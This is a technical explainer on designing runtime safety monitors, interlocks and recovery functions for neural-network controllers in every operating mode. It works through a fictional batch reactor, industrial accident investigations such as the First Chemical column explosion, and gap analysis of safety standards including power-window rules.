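# Specifying Safety Monitors and Interlocks for Learned Controllers in Every Operating Mode

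## Learned controllers, monitors, interlocks and operating modes

A control system keeps a physical process, which engineers call the plant, close to the condition its operators want. It works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the plant, a controller compares the measurement with the target and computes a command, an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out the command, and the sensors measure the result. A household thermostat and an airliner's flight computer both run this kind of loop, though the flight computer runs it much faster.

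Engineers usually write a controller as a program, working from a list of requirements. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or by trial and error. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical weights are adjusted during training until the outputs score well. Networks are attractive where a conventional program would be too slow, too large or too hard to write. For example, the table of advice behind ACAS X, the planned successor to today's aircraft collision-avoidance system, takes up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares that with the 512 megabytes of memory in a current flight management computer. A network trained to reproduce the table can be far smaller.

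### Why a learned controller has no traceable requirements

Developers establish trust in conventional safety software by tracing between requirements and code. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, they link each requirement to the code that implements it and link the code back to the requirements. They have to show that the program does what the requirements specify "and nothing else" (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). They show that it does nothing else partly through structural coverage analysis, in which they run the tests derived from the requirements and look for code that no test reached, because that code may implement a function the requirements don't include.

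Neither step works on a neural network. Requirements cannot be linked to individual weights, because a single weight means nothing to a human reader. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that the network's source code is in effect its training process and its weights, and that the requirements document specifies neither. Coverage fails because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore score 100%.

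More testing does not fix this, because no finite set of tests can certify a large input space. Mathematical proof is a partial solution. The solver Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. For two simplified collision-avoidance systems, Christensen and colleagues ran each network on every point of a grid of possible encounters and stored the right answer wherever the network gave a wrong one. They then placed a checker in front of the network that looks up the stored answers first, which makes the combination correct at every grid point. This works because the original table already holds the correct answer for each point and so provides a complete specification before training, whereas no such table exists for running a chemical plant or steering a car.

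Regulators have so far kept learned components out of the most critical jobs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the European aviation regulator, will at first accept none at assurance levels A and B, the two highest, and that the first edition of ED-324, a joint European and American standard for machine learning in aviation, will cover only levels C and D. For more critical jobs, much of the assurance has to come from outside the network. The *WG-114* page of EUROCAE, the European standards body involved, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion study of reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, has a target date in mid-2027.

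### The parts of the protection

Process engineers put separate protection around their controllers long before neural networks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes ordinary control, which keeps the plant within its normal operating limits, from protection, which detects the onset of a hazard and keeps the plant within its wider safe operating limits.

A *monitor* is a component that checks the system or the controller while it runs and determines whether protection must act. The part of a car's anti-lock brakes that detects a skidding wheel is a monitor. A *trip* is an automatic protective action that starts when a measured quantity crosses a limit, and the *setpoint* is the measured value at which designers intend the trip to start. A household circuit breaker trips when the current grows too large.

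An *interlock* prevents an action, or forces one, unless stated conditions hold. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift, whose doors cannot open while it moves and which cannot move while its doors are open. According to HSE, an interlock resets itself by nature, whereas a trip should need someone to reset it, as at a household fuse box, unless the designers can justify an automatic reset.

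A *permissive* is an interlock condition that must be true before the system allows an action, a mode change or the blocking of a trip. For example, many automatic cars will not shift out of park until the driver presses the brake. LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits* describes an industrial example, the burner of a large furnace. Switches for fuel pressure, air flow, damper position and door position are wired in series, so the burner cannot start if any switch is open.

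A *recovery function* is a simpler, assured controller or action that takes over and keeps the system safe. It need not do the original job well. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) makes a similar point with the example of an airliner's oxygen mask, which does less than a pressurised cabin but delivers the oxygen that keeps passengers alive.

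The recovery function is meant to bring the system to a *safe state*, in which the hazard is acceptably controlled. For a car with a failing engine, that might mean standing still on the hard shoulder. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its nearest equivalent may be to circle at a safe height. Some plants become safe when the power goes off, but others need equipment such as emergency cooling to keep working. HSE counts every pump and power supply that such an action depends on as part of the protective system.

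A *bypass* is a deliberate, temporary disabling of a monitor, trip or interlock, like taking the battery out of a smoke alarm before frying something.

### The runtime assurance pattern

Runtime assurance is the arrangement of monitor, switch and recovery function around a controller that nobody can fully assure. On each pass round the control loop, the simplest version works like this:

1. Sensors report the state of the plant to the learned controller, the monitor and the recovery function.
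2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor checks the state, and usually the proposed command too, against limits that engineers fixed beforehand.
4. If the check passes, the switch sends the proposed command to the plant unchanged.
5. If the check fails, the switch sends the recovery function's command instead.
6. Once the danger has passed, a release rule determines when the learned controller gets the plant back. Some designs hand it back at once. Others hold on until a separate condition is met or a person resets the system.

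The plant receives the recovery command u_b when the switching condition is true and the desired command u_des otherwise. Some designs replace the switch with a filter that changes the desired command only as much as needed to make it safe.

The controller under supervision can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its monitor continually projects the path that this one recovery manoeuvre would follow, and the manoeuvre begins when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain.

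Auto GCAS therefore tests whether the recovery would still work, which is stricter than testing for a collision. The *safe set* is the set of states from which the recovery function can still keep the system within its limits. For example, a car heading for a wall at speed v and distance d, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2ad. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres, the car has not yet broken any limit, but a crash is already certain. On ice, a is much smaller, so the safe set shrinks.

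The pattern comes from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which was designed to let engineers safely replace control software on a running system. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process, and Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) generalised the idea.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, a verified checker confirms that the result is in order, and a slow, verified program sorts the list again if the result is wrong or late. Control is harder than sorting because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha's system therefore rejects only commands that might carry the plant beyond the region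 where the simple controller can stabilise it. He cites the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws.

Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because its safety argument does not depend on what is inside the network. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof for the monitor and the recovery function, provided the plant and its limits stay the same. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still puts a Simplex layer at the bottom of its scheme for systems that contain large language and vision models.

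Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a temperature limit, but a monitor for "do not hit a pedestrian" has to recognise pedestrians, which brings back much of the original difficulty. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller. The more often the controller needs the protection, the more often a dangerous excursion gets through. A trip that fails one time in a hundred lets through about one dangerous excursion a century if it has to act once a year, but roughly one every eight years if a poor controller makes it act every month. A human operator is less reliable still. HSE assumes that, in a well-designed system, an operator typically fails to act correctly about one time in ten.

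### Operating modes and transitions

An *operating mode* is a named condition of the system in which a particular set of functions, limits and hazards applies. Nuclear engineers define modes by measurement. The *Operational mode* entry from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defines a mode as one combination of core reactivity condition, power level and average coolant temperature. A *transition* is the passage from one mode to another, including the time when neither mode's assumptions fully hold. A car pulling away on a hill is in transition while the driver is releasing the handbrake and the engine is not yet holding the car against the slope.

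An automatic recovery that saves lives in one operating mode can be dangerous in another. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid automatic recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow. An aircraft on final approach is descending towards the ground intentionally, and a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. The pilot has to provide the protection in those modes. If a learned controller were flying, it would have no protection there unless somebody had specified another monitor and another recovery function for those modes.

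Gaps of this kind arise easily because engineers usually write protection with normal operation in mind, which takes up most of the plant's time and supplies most of the data. With a conventional controller, a forgotten mode often shows up in the code as a missing branch or a default that a reviewer can question. A neural network has no missing branch to find, because it turns any set of numbers of the right length into an output, whether or not anyone specified what that output should be. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that, in the engineering terms the US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed, anything a model produces from inputs outside its design domain counts as unintended behaviour.

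Cofer and his team at Collins Aerospace produced such behaviour deliberately. They trained a network to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the taxiway centreline from camera images, using only pictures taken in the morning. At four in the afternoon, the network still produced estimates for steering, and separate monitors had to intervene to maintain safety. The monitors caught a fault that the team had planted, but finding conditions that nobody has thought of is harder.

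### The example reactor

The worked example is a fictional batch reactor, a closed vessel in which operators mix ingredients, heat them until they react, and empty out the product before starting again. The reaction also gives off heat, and the contents must never exceed 180 °C. A neural network sets the heating and cooling, and its developers trained it only on data from full production. The reactor has six operating modes.

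| Mode | What happens | What the training data lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | The vessel is empty and idle, ready for a batch | An empty vessel |
| Start-up | Operators fill the vessel and heat the contents towards reaction temperature | Cold contents and a changing liquid level |
| Production | A full batch reacts at working temperature | Nothing routine |
| Low load | A part-filled vessel reacts | A small volume of liquid, which heats up faster |
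| Shutdown | The contents cool until operators can empty the vessel | A long fall in temperature while some reaction may continue |
| Maintenance | People work on the vessel and its instruments | Missing or false readings, and valves out of service |

With half the liquid in the vessel, the same heating raises the temperature roughly twice as fast, so a trip set far enough below 180 °C for production may act too late at low load. A recovery function that shuts off the heat and opens the cooling valve suits a full, hot batch, but during maintenance it may provide no cooling because the water is off, or it may move a valve while someone has a hand in it.

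Standby can be hazardous even though nothing is reacting. The thermometer might read 20 °C, a value absent from the training data, and the network will still compute a heating command from it. If the network was trained to warm a batch that has cooled a little, it may well command full heat on an empty vessel.

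## Listing every mode, transition and low-power state

The example reactor's six modes are the ones its operators would name if asked. A list made that way tends to leave out conditions outside production, such as an idle vessel that still contains material. In October 2002, a distillation column in that condition exploded at the First Chemical Corporation plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, while its operators thought it was isolated and in standby.

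### The First Chemical explosion

The 145-foot column separated the three forms of mononitrotoluene (MNT), a chemical used to make dyes and rubber. MNT can decompose violently if it gets too hot or stays moderately hot for long enough. In normal operation, steam heated the bottom of the column to about 350 °F (177 °C), and the process removed the heat.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire* (2003), a federal investigation report, traces the accident back to 7 September, when operators stopped the feed because of an upstream fault. About 1,200 gallons of MNT stayed in the column, with the steam on and the liquid recirculating. On 22 September, a fire elsewhere on the site made the steam supply uncertain, so operators closed the manual steam valves and the control system commanded the automatic ones to close. The column should then have cooled to about ambient temperature. Nobody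 was watching it over the next five days, and the temperature at the bottom never fell below 300 °F (149 °C).

The column cooled after the plant shut down its boilers for maintenance on 29 September, because there was no steam to leak through the closed valves. The boilers came back on 5 October. Leaking steam heated the bottom of the column to about 415 °F (213 °C), and the temperature kept rising for eight days. On 12 October, a high-level alarm sounded for a tray near the top, where vapour had probably condensed. An operator silenced it. By the next morning the bottom had passed 450 °F (232 °C), and at about 5:25 the column burst. Flying glass injured three operators in a control room 50 feet away. A six-ton piece of the column landed 1,100 feet away, about 50 feet from a large crude oil tank.

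Tests after the accident showed that one of the closed valves leaked more than 180 pounds of steam an hour. Laboratory measurements suggested that MNT held at 415 °F would take about 35 days to start heating itself, but only a little over one day at 454 °F. So there was probably about a week in which shutting off the steam properly would have prevented the explosion. Seven of the column's eight temperature sensors were working and sent readings to the operators' screens, but they had no alarms, and no interlock cut off the steam at high temperature. The pressure relief valve was 3 inches across, and the investigators' contractor estimated that it would have needed to be 58 inches across to handle a runaway reaction.

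First Chemical already had the right interlock on another column at the same site. In 1996 it had studied the hazards of distilling MNT in batches and added a device that stopped the heating if the temperature rose too high. It never did the same study for the continuous column, which held less material and had run for years without trouble. But once operators shut that column down with liquid inside, conditions resembled those in the batch column. The written emergency shutdown procedure covered a loss of steam or cooling water, but not isolating the column because of trouble in another unit, and it gave no guidance on what to watch while the column was down. The investigators wrote that procedures should "address all modes of operation", and that instruments should work even in an extended shutdown.

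Two errors here matter when listing modes. "Standby" described the flow of material through the column but not the 1,200 gallons sitting in it. The operators also inferred from the valve positions that no heat was entering the column, although the control system was recording steam flow through the line all along.

### How dangerous start-up and shutdown are

The commonly quoted figures for incidents during start-up and shutdown are old. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2018 digest, *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*, states that incidents are five times more frequent during start-up than during normal operation. For this figure it cites a 1995 book from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, which relied on loss data published in 1992 by the insurance broker Marsh. The digest also cites a 2010 article by Ostrowski and Keim for the finding that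 half of refinery incidents happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

It is unclear whether "five times" compares numbers of incidents or incidents per hour. The digest adds that most incidents happen during start-up, which takes up only a small part of a plant's life. If "five times" compares hourly rates, start-up would have to take up more than a sixth of the plant's time to account for most incidents, and that is hardly a small part.

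Newer and better-described numbers come from Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*. They took 100 fires and explosions at oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, each costing more than $50 million, and recorded the operating mode at the time. They separated failures of the metal or its joints, mostly from corrosion, from everything else. Their percentages work out to these counts:

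| Operating mode | Corrosion and joint failures | Other losses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Non-routine or infrequent | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Abnormal or unplanned | 3 | 14 | 17 |

Pipes mostly corrode through during normal running, and better protection during start-up would not have prevented those losses. But only five of the 57 losses with other causes happened during normal running. Start-up preceded 19 of the 100 losses, switching between pieces of equipment nine, and planned shutdown none. Jarvis and Goddard warn against treating these figures as a detailed statistical analysis, and their threshold leaves out accidents that killed people but cost little.

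Turning the counts into a rate requires knowing how long plants spend in each mode. If start-up took 2% of the hours, which is only a guess, and normal running took 90%, an hour of start-up would be about 24 times as likely to produce a major loss as an hour of normal running. In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), Trish Kerin, then director of the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, said she knew of nobody who kept general statistics on start-ups or shutdowns.

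More recent publications add little. Clarke's *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (2022) extended the review to 140 losses, but its only percentages by mode come from the 2016 analysis. Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025* has one new entry, a refinery fire in California in February 2025 that began during preparations for maintenance. The evidence that time outside normal running is disproportionately dangerous seems fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and none of these sources gives separate figures for plants with learned controllers.

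### Building the list

A more reliable list starts from the physical variables that make one mode different from another. For most systems, these are the energy supply, the flow of material, the equipment that is running, who or what is in control, and the status of the controller. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the variables, and give each one a few values that an instrument can confirm.
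2. Write out every combination.
3. Strike out the combinations that are physically impossible, with a written reason for each.
4. Divide the rest into those the designers intend and those they forbid.
5. Group the intended combinations that need the same protection, and name each group.
6. Look for a single combination that covers two situations needing different protection. If there is one, add a variable and start again.

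Suppose one ingredient flows into the example reactor while the batch reacts. The feed can be off, low or full. The heater and the agitator, which stirs the contents, can each be off or on. Power comes from the mains or a backup supply. The learned controller is active, the recovery function is active, or control is off. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations.

The wiring makes 28 of them impossible:

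| Reason | Combinations struck out |
|---|---|
| The heater has no connection to the backup supply | 18 |
| The feed pump has no connection to it either, so at most a low flow can drain in by gravity | 6 more |
| The computer that runs the network has no connection to it | 4 more |

A combination has to stay on the list if only a relay, a valve, a program or a rule prevents it. "Heater on, control off" stays because the heater's relay, which should open when control stops, can weld shut. An engineer at First Chemical could have made the same mistake by striking out "column isolated, steam entering" on the assumption that a valve would keep the steam out.

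Of the 44 combinations left, the designers intend 15, which fall into eight modes:

| Mode | Feed | Heater | Agitator | Power | In control | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Full | Either | On | Mains | Network | 2 |
| Low load | Low | Either | On | Mains | Network | 2 |
| Start-up | Off | On | On | Mains | Network | 1 |
| Shutdown | Off | Off | On | Mains | Network | 1 |
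| Standby | Off | Off | Off | Mains | Network | 1 |
| Maintenance | Off | Off | Either | Either | Control off | 4 |
| Recovery | Off | Off | Either | Mains | Recovery function | 2 |
| Recovery on backup power | Off | Off | Either | Backup | Recovery function | 2 |

The original six modes did not include the two recovery modes. The other 29 combinations are possible but forbidden, and monitors should detect them. In five, the network is feeding or heating an unstirred vessel. In 12, heat or feed is still entering while the recovery function is active, and in another 12, it is still entering with control off. First Chemical's column was in the equivalent of "heater on, control off" for its last eight days.

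Step 6 shows that the table is missing a variable for the vessel's contents, which can be nothing, a cold batch or a hot batch. Without it, filling a cold vessel at full flow looks identical to production with the heater off, and an empty vessel in standby looks identical to one with a hot batch left in it. Adding the variable gives 216 combinations, of which the same three reasons rule out 84. It also adds a ninth mode to the list, *charged standby*, in which a batch sits in the idle vessel.

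Transitions need their own list. Among n modes there are n(n − 1) possible direct transitions, so a system with nine modes has 72. Designers will forbid many of these, such as going straight from maintenance to production. For each transition they allow, they should write down what starts it, what must be true first, the order of the steps, how long it may take, and what happens if it stops halfway.

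If mains power fails during production, the heater, the feed pump and the computer running the network all stop at once. If the backup generator needs 15 seconds to start, the agitator also stops for that time, while the reaction continues to give off heat. Neither "production" nor "recovery on backup power" describes those 15 seconds.

### States that people leave out

**Equipment on standby can still hold stored energy.** The glossary in the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* uses "standby" both for a machine that is normally idle but ready to run, such as an emergency generator, and for equipment that operators keep in "warm circulation" while they look for a fault. Even a cold spare can be dangerous. At the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, a spare heat exchanger was closed off for 16 months, during which it filled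 with propane through a valve that leaked or that somebody had opened by mistake. In June 2013, hot water began to flow through the exchanger while closed valves cut it off from the pressure relief system. Clarke reports that it exploded about three minutes later. Two people died and 167 were injured.

A battery-powered monitor may sleep between readings. If it wakes every ten minutes, a batch warming by 2.5 °C a minute gains 25 °C between readings. A batch at 159 °C, just under a trip at 160 °C, would be at 184 °C by the next reading. "Monitor asleep" and "monitor without power" therefore both belong in the table as values. First Chemical's control system lost power for a day during the shutdown, and its hard drive failed two days later.

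**Restart after a trip.** An emergency shutdown may leave equipment in a different condition from a planned one. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020), a conference paper that distinguishes ten start-up and shutdown modes, raises the possibility that a restart after an emergency needs its own procedure. In August 2020, a fire at Chevron's refinery in Pasadena, Texas, followed such a restart. A power failure had forced an emergency shutdown, and light crude oil had flowed into a tank meant for heavy residue, where it would not be expected in an ordinary start-up. When the unit restarted the next morning, material hotter than usual went into the same tank. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Reports* (2025), the mixture gave off enough vapour to tear the roof open.

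**Maintenance.** Opening equipment lets air in and takes instruments out of use. The 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, happened during a scheduled maintenance shutdown. In Safety+Health's *CSB video on refinery explosion highlights hazards of transient operations*, the lead investigator stresses that operators need to understand how air can enter and build up inside equipment that handles flammable material.

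**Running on the recovery function.** A plant may stay in recovery for hours while engineers look for the fault, though designers often think of recovery as brief. Cooling water or battery charge that is ample for ten minutes may run out in that time.

**States of the learned controller.** Many networks take in a stretch of recent readings, say the last ten minutes. At switch-on there are none, so the software substitutes zeros or copies, and the network bases its first commands on these filler values. This *warm-up* recurs whenever the network takes over from the recovery function, because the recent readings then reflect another controller's commands. In *online learning*, the weights change while the plant runs, so last month's tests were run on a different version of the controller. Installing a new model version has the same effect all at once. Treating the installation as a transition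 is safer, with a trial period in which the new version computes commands that do not reach the plant.

### Hazard analysis by mode and transition

Engineers can use the list to ask what could go wrong in each mode. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits this because it covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the controllers and the processes they control, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

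An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context usually decides the matter. An airliner's automatic brakes must act during the landing roll, and the same command during a normal take-off could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. The list of modes supplies the contexts. The handbook gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe, so nine modes produce 36 questions about each command. Here is one answer of each kind for the reactor's command to open the cooling valve:

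| How the command is unsafe | Mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Charged standby | The idle batch warms up and the valve stays closed |
| Given | Maintenance | The valve moves while someone is working on it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Low load | The valve opens at a temperature that suits a full batch, too late for a small one |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Shutdown | The valve closes while some reaction continues |

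Thomas writes each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The charged-standby case becomes: "The learned controller / does not give / the command to open the cooling valve / while a batch in the idle vessel is warming / hazard: contents exceed 180 °C." Reversing this statement gives the constraint that the cooling valve must open whenever a batch in the idle vessel is warming.

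The last step is to find causes. The network has no training data from an unstirred vessel, so it may respond to the rising temperature with almost any command. With the agitator off, the thermometer may sit in a cool layer while the liquid elsewhere gets hotter. Or the network may give the right command but get no cooling because someone has closed the water supply for repairs. STPA also covers cases like this, in which the plant does not carry out a correct command, as happened at First Chemical after the control system sent the command to close the steam valves.

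A controller can also be wrong about which mode it is in. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer disabled the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. The software worked as designed, but its internal model of the craft was wrong. Engineers should therefore analyse the signal that selects the mode as carefully as the commands that depend on it.

Start-up and shutdown also need a study that follows the written procedure. The usual method in the process industries is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a design and considers deviations such as "no flow" or "more pressure". Clarke finds that many sites concentrate on steady running. He recommends listing the transient operations during the ordinary study, obtaining or writing a procedure for each, and checking that every shift follows the same version. The team then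 examines each procedure step by step with experienced operators and maintenance staff. Some steps need checking on site because, for example, a valve may be out of reach.

Suppose the reactor's start-up procedure is to close the drain, fill the vessel, start the agitator, turn on the heat and hand control to the network. For each step, the team asks what happens if someone skips it, does it early, does only part of it or does it to the wrong vessel. If someone doesn't start the agitator, the vessel enters one of the forbidden combinations, so the team can recommend a permissive that keeps the heater off until the agitator turns.

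"The wrong vessel" is a realistic deviation. In 2004, an operator at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, was supposed to drain a reactor after cleaning. He apparently went to an identical reactor that was in production, and he bypassed the interlock that kept its bottom valve shut. The resulting explosion killed five people. Clarke notes that neither of the plant's earlier hazard studies had covered cleaning. A missing step can also cause an accident. At PBF Energy's refinery in Delaware City in 2020, the start-up procedure lacked the steps for clearing oxygen from the equipment. Operators opened a valve expecting nitrogen, but it released butane, which escaped through six open vents and caught fire.

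### Whether the list is complete

Engineers can prove that a list is complete for the variables they have chosen. Of the reactor's 72 combinations, 28 are impossible, 15 are intended and 29 are forbidden, so every combination is accounted for. Software can make the same check on much larger tables. The check cannot show that the variables are sufficient. The first version of the reactor's table passed even though it did not mention the vessel's contents.

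Engineers need evidence from outside the table to look for missing variables. They can run a year of plant records through the mode definitions and investigate every period that fits no mode, or that fits a mode the operators would not have said they were in. They can compare their list with accident reports and with published lists from other plants. They can also walk round the equipment. Kerin once followed the pipework for a job that needed isolating and found a connection nobody had known about.

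A plant's records also allow a rough estimate of the chance that the next mode change will be of a kind missing from them. The Good–Turing method from statistics divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the records contain 400 mode changes, and six kinds appear only once, the chance is about 6/400, or 1.5%. The estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, so it is of little use for a rare emergency or a plant that has just been modified.

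A company's own assurance is weak evidence. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Reactive Explosion at First Chemical Corp* records that First Chemical audited itself in 2001, the year before the explosion, and declared its documentation of material hazards complete.

Since nobody can rule out a missing mode, the list needs an entry for an unknown mode. When the measurements match no named mode, or are inconsistent with the mode that the control system has selected, the recovery function should take over from the network and an alarm should alert an operator. The recovery function's response is harder to choose, because opening the cooling valve is right in some modes but dangerous in maintenance. The designers have to choose the response that does the least harm across all the modes the plant might be in, and record the cases in which it would be wrong.

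## Finding the functions and modes a standard leaves unguarded

When engineers write protection requirements, they usually start from a standard, a published set of requirements that a regulator or an industry body maintains. The standard is based on a particular picture of how the system runs, which may leave out half of the modes on the engineers' list. A design can therefore comply with every clause and still have a mode in which nothing guards against a hazard.

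### The clause-by-mode matrix

Engineers can find these modes by setting the standard's clauses against their own list in a table:

1. List the safety functions down the side. A safety function is a job that the protection has to do, such as shutting off the heat. The functions should come from the hazard analysis, because a list copied from the standard cannot reveal a function that the standard lacks.
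2. Put the modes across the top, along with any transition long enough to matter.
3. In each cell, write the clause that requires this function in this mode, and any condition attached to it. If there is no such clause, write "none".
4. Check whether the mode always satisfies the condition. If it doesn't, treat the cell as "none" for the times when the condition fails.
5. For every "none", either write a new requirement or forbid operation in that mode.

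Suppose the example reactor's owner has an old company standard for heated vessels. It applies "while a batch is being made" and has four clauses:

- **Clause 1:** If the vessel is more than half full, a trip must shut off the heater when the contents get too hot.
- **Clause 2:** Cooling water must be available.
- **Clause 3:** An operator must stop the feed if the agitator stops.
- **Clause 4:** The heating controls must stay safe if any one part fails.

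Here is the matrix for four of the nine modes, assuming that a low-load batch fills less than half the vessel:

| Safety function | Production | Low load | Charged standby | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut off the heat before 180 °C | Clause 1 | None | None | None |
| Keep cooling water available | Clause 2 | Clause 2 | None | None |
| Stop the feed if the agitator stops | Clause 3, if an operator notices | Clause 3, if an operator notices | None | None |
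| Block a dangerous heating command | Clause 4, if a part has failed | Clause 4, if a part has failed | None | None |
| Keep the valves still while people work on the vessel | None | None | None | None |

Three of the 20 cells contain a clause that always applies. Four contain a clause that applies only under a condition that may not hold, and 13 are empty.

In charged standby, the engineers might require the temperature trip to stay active whenever the vessel holds a batch. In maintenance, it is simpler to ban anyone from starting work until the vessel is empty, because then there is no batch to cool. Something must enforce the ban, such as a permissive that releases the maintenance keys only when the vessel is empty.

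Sometimes a "none" looks harmless because the hazard is physically impossible. For example, the heater cannot overheat a batch on backup power because it has no connection to the backup supply. The engineers should still write a requirement that the heater stay disconnected from that supply. Otherwise, an electrician could connect it years later without knowing that safety in that mode depended on the missing connection.

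### Why the gaps arise

It helps to sort the gaps by cause, since each cause tends to show up in a standard's wording:

| Cause of the gap | Wording to look for | Example in the reactor's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Function out of scope | A scope section that names only some hazards | The standard covers temperature but not moving valves |
| Mode out of scope | "In operation", "while running" | The standard does not apply in charged standby |
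| Threshold | "Above", "more than", a minimum size or power | Clause 1 does not apply to a small batch |
| Assumed human action | "The operator must", "under supervision" | Clause 3 works only if someone notices that the agitator has stopped |
| Type of cause excluded | "Failure", "fault", "malfunction" | Clause 4 does not apply if every part works and the network commands too much heat |

A threshold may be intentional. For instance, nuclear plants have permissives that block certain trips at low power. The engineer then has to find out what protects the plant below the threshold.

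The causes of harm that a standard excludes matter especially for learned controllers. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a sensor sending a false reading or a chip corrupting a command. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the system's intended behaviour is not good enough for the situation or because somebody misuses it in a foreseeable way. For example, a camera system might miss a pedestrian against a low sun.

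Cofer's taxiing network, trained only on morning pictures, created the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 describes when it ran in the afternoon with nothing broken. A team that looked only for malfunctions could have shown that the camera, computer and wiring all worked and still have missed the hazard. A matrix for a learned controller therefore needs two rows for a function such as "block a dangerous command", one for commands caused by a fault and one for commands from a network that is running as built.

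### Power windows

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 118, the US standard for power windows, shows how a small change in the way people operate a device can leave a hazard unguarded. A closing window can strangle a child or crush a finger, and the protection the standard requires depends on how and when the window closes.

Paragraph S4 applies to ordinary driving. With a few exceptions, such as a short-range remote control, it lets the windows work only when the ignition is on, because the driver or another responsible person will then be present and can react. Paragraph S5 allows a window to close unsupervised, for example when the car detects rain, but the window must reverse if it meets an obstruction. At a closing speed of 100 mm a second, it must reverse within 0.015 seconds, which limits the squeeze to about 1.5 mm. Paragraph S6 requires switches that a person must pull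 to close the window, so that a child kneeling on the armrest cannot close it by accident.

In a matrix, "reverse on meeting an obstruction" has S5 under unsupervised closing and "none" under supervised closing. The missing requirement may be acceptable while the driver has to hold the switch, because letting go stops the window. But a one-touch window keeps closing after the driver taps the switch and looks away. S4 still applies to it, although the human action that S4 relies on is much less likely.

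In February 2008, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to consider requiring automatic reversal on all power windows. NHTSA's proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Power-operated window, partition, and roof panel systems* (2009), would have required it only on one-touch windows, to "close this gap". Carmakers supported the proposal. Safety groups, several suppliers and some individuals wanted reversal on every power window, and members of Congress thought the proposal fell short of what they had intended.

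The best argument for automatic reversal on every window is that a driver can close a rear window from the front seat without seeing a child's head in it. Neither a pull-to-close switch nor a lock on the rear switches prevents this, because the driver is deliberately closing the window from the front. NHTSA wrote that reversal might be the only current technology that could prevent such a case. It estimated that power windows caused six deaths and 12 critical injuries a year, and that safer switches would prevent 62.5% of them. That left about two deaths and four critical injuries a year for automatic reversal to prevent.

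These estimates were based on little evidence. The agency found 12 deaths in two years of death certificates, but only three of the certificates had enough detail to show what would have prevented the death, which in all three cases was a safer switch. The 62.5% was just the midpoint of a range from 50% to 75%.

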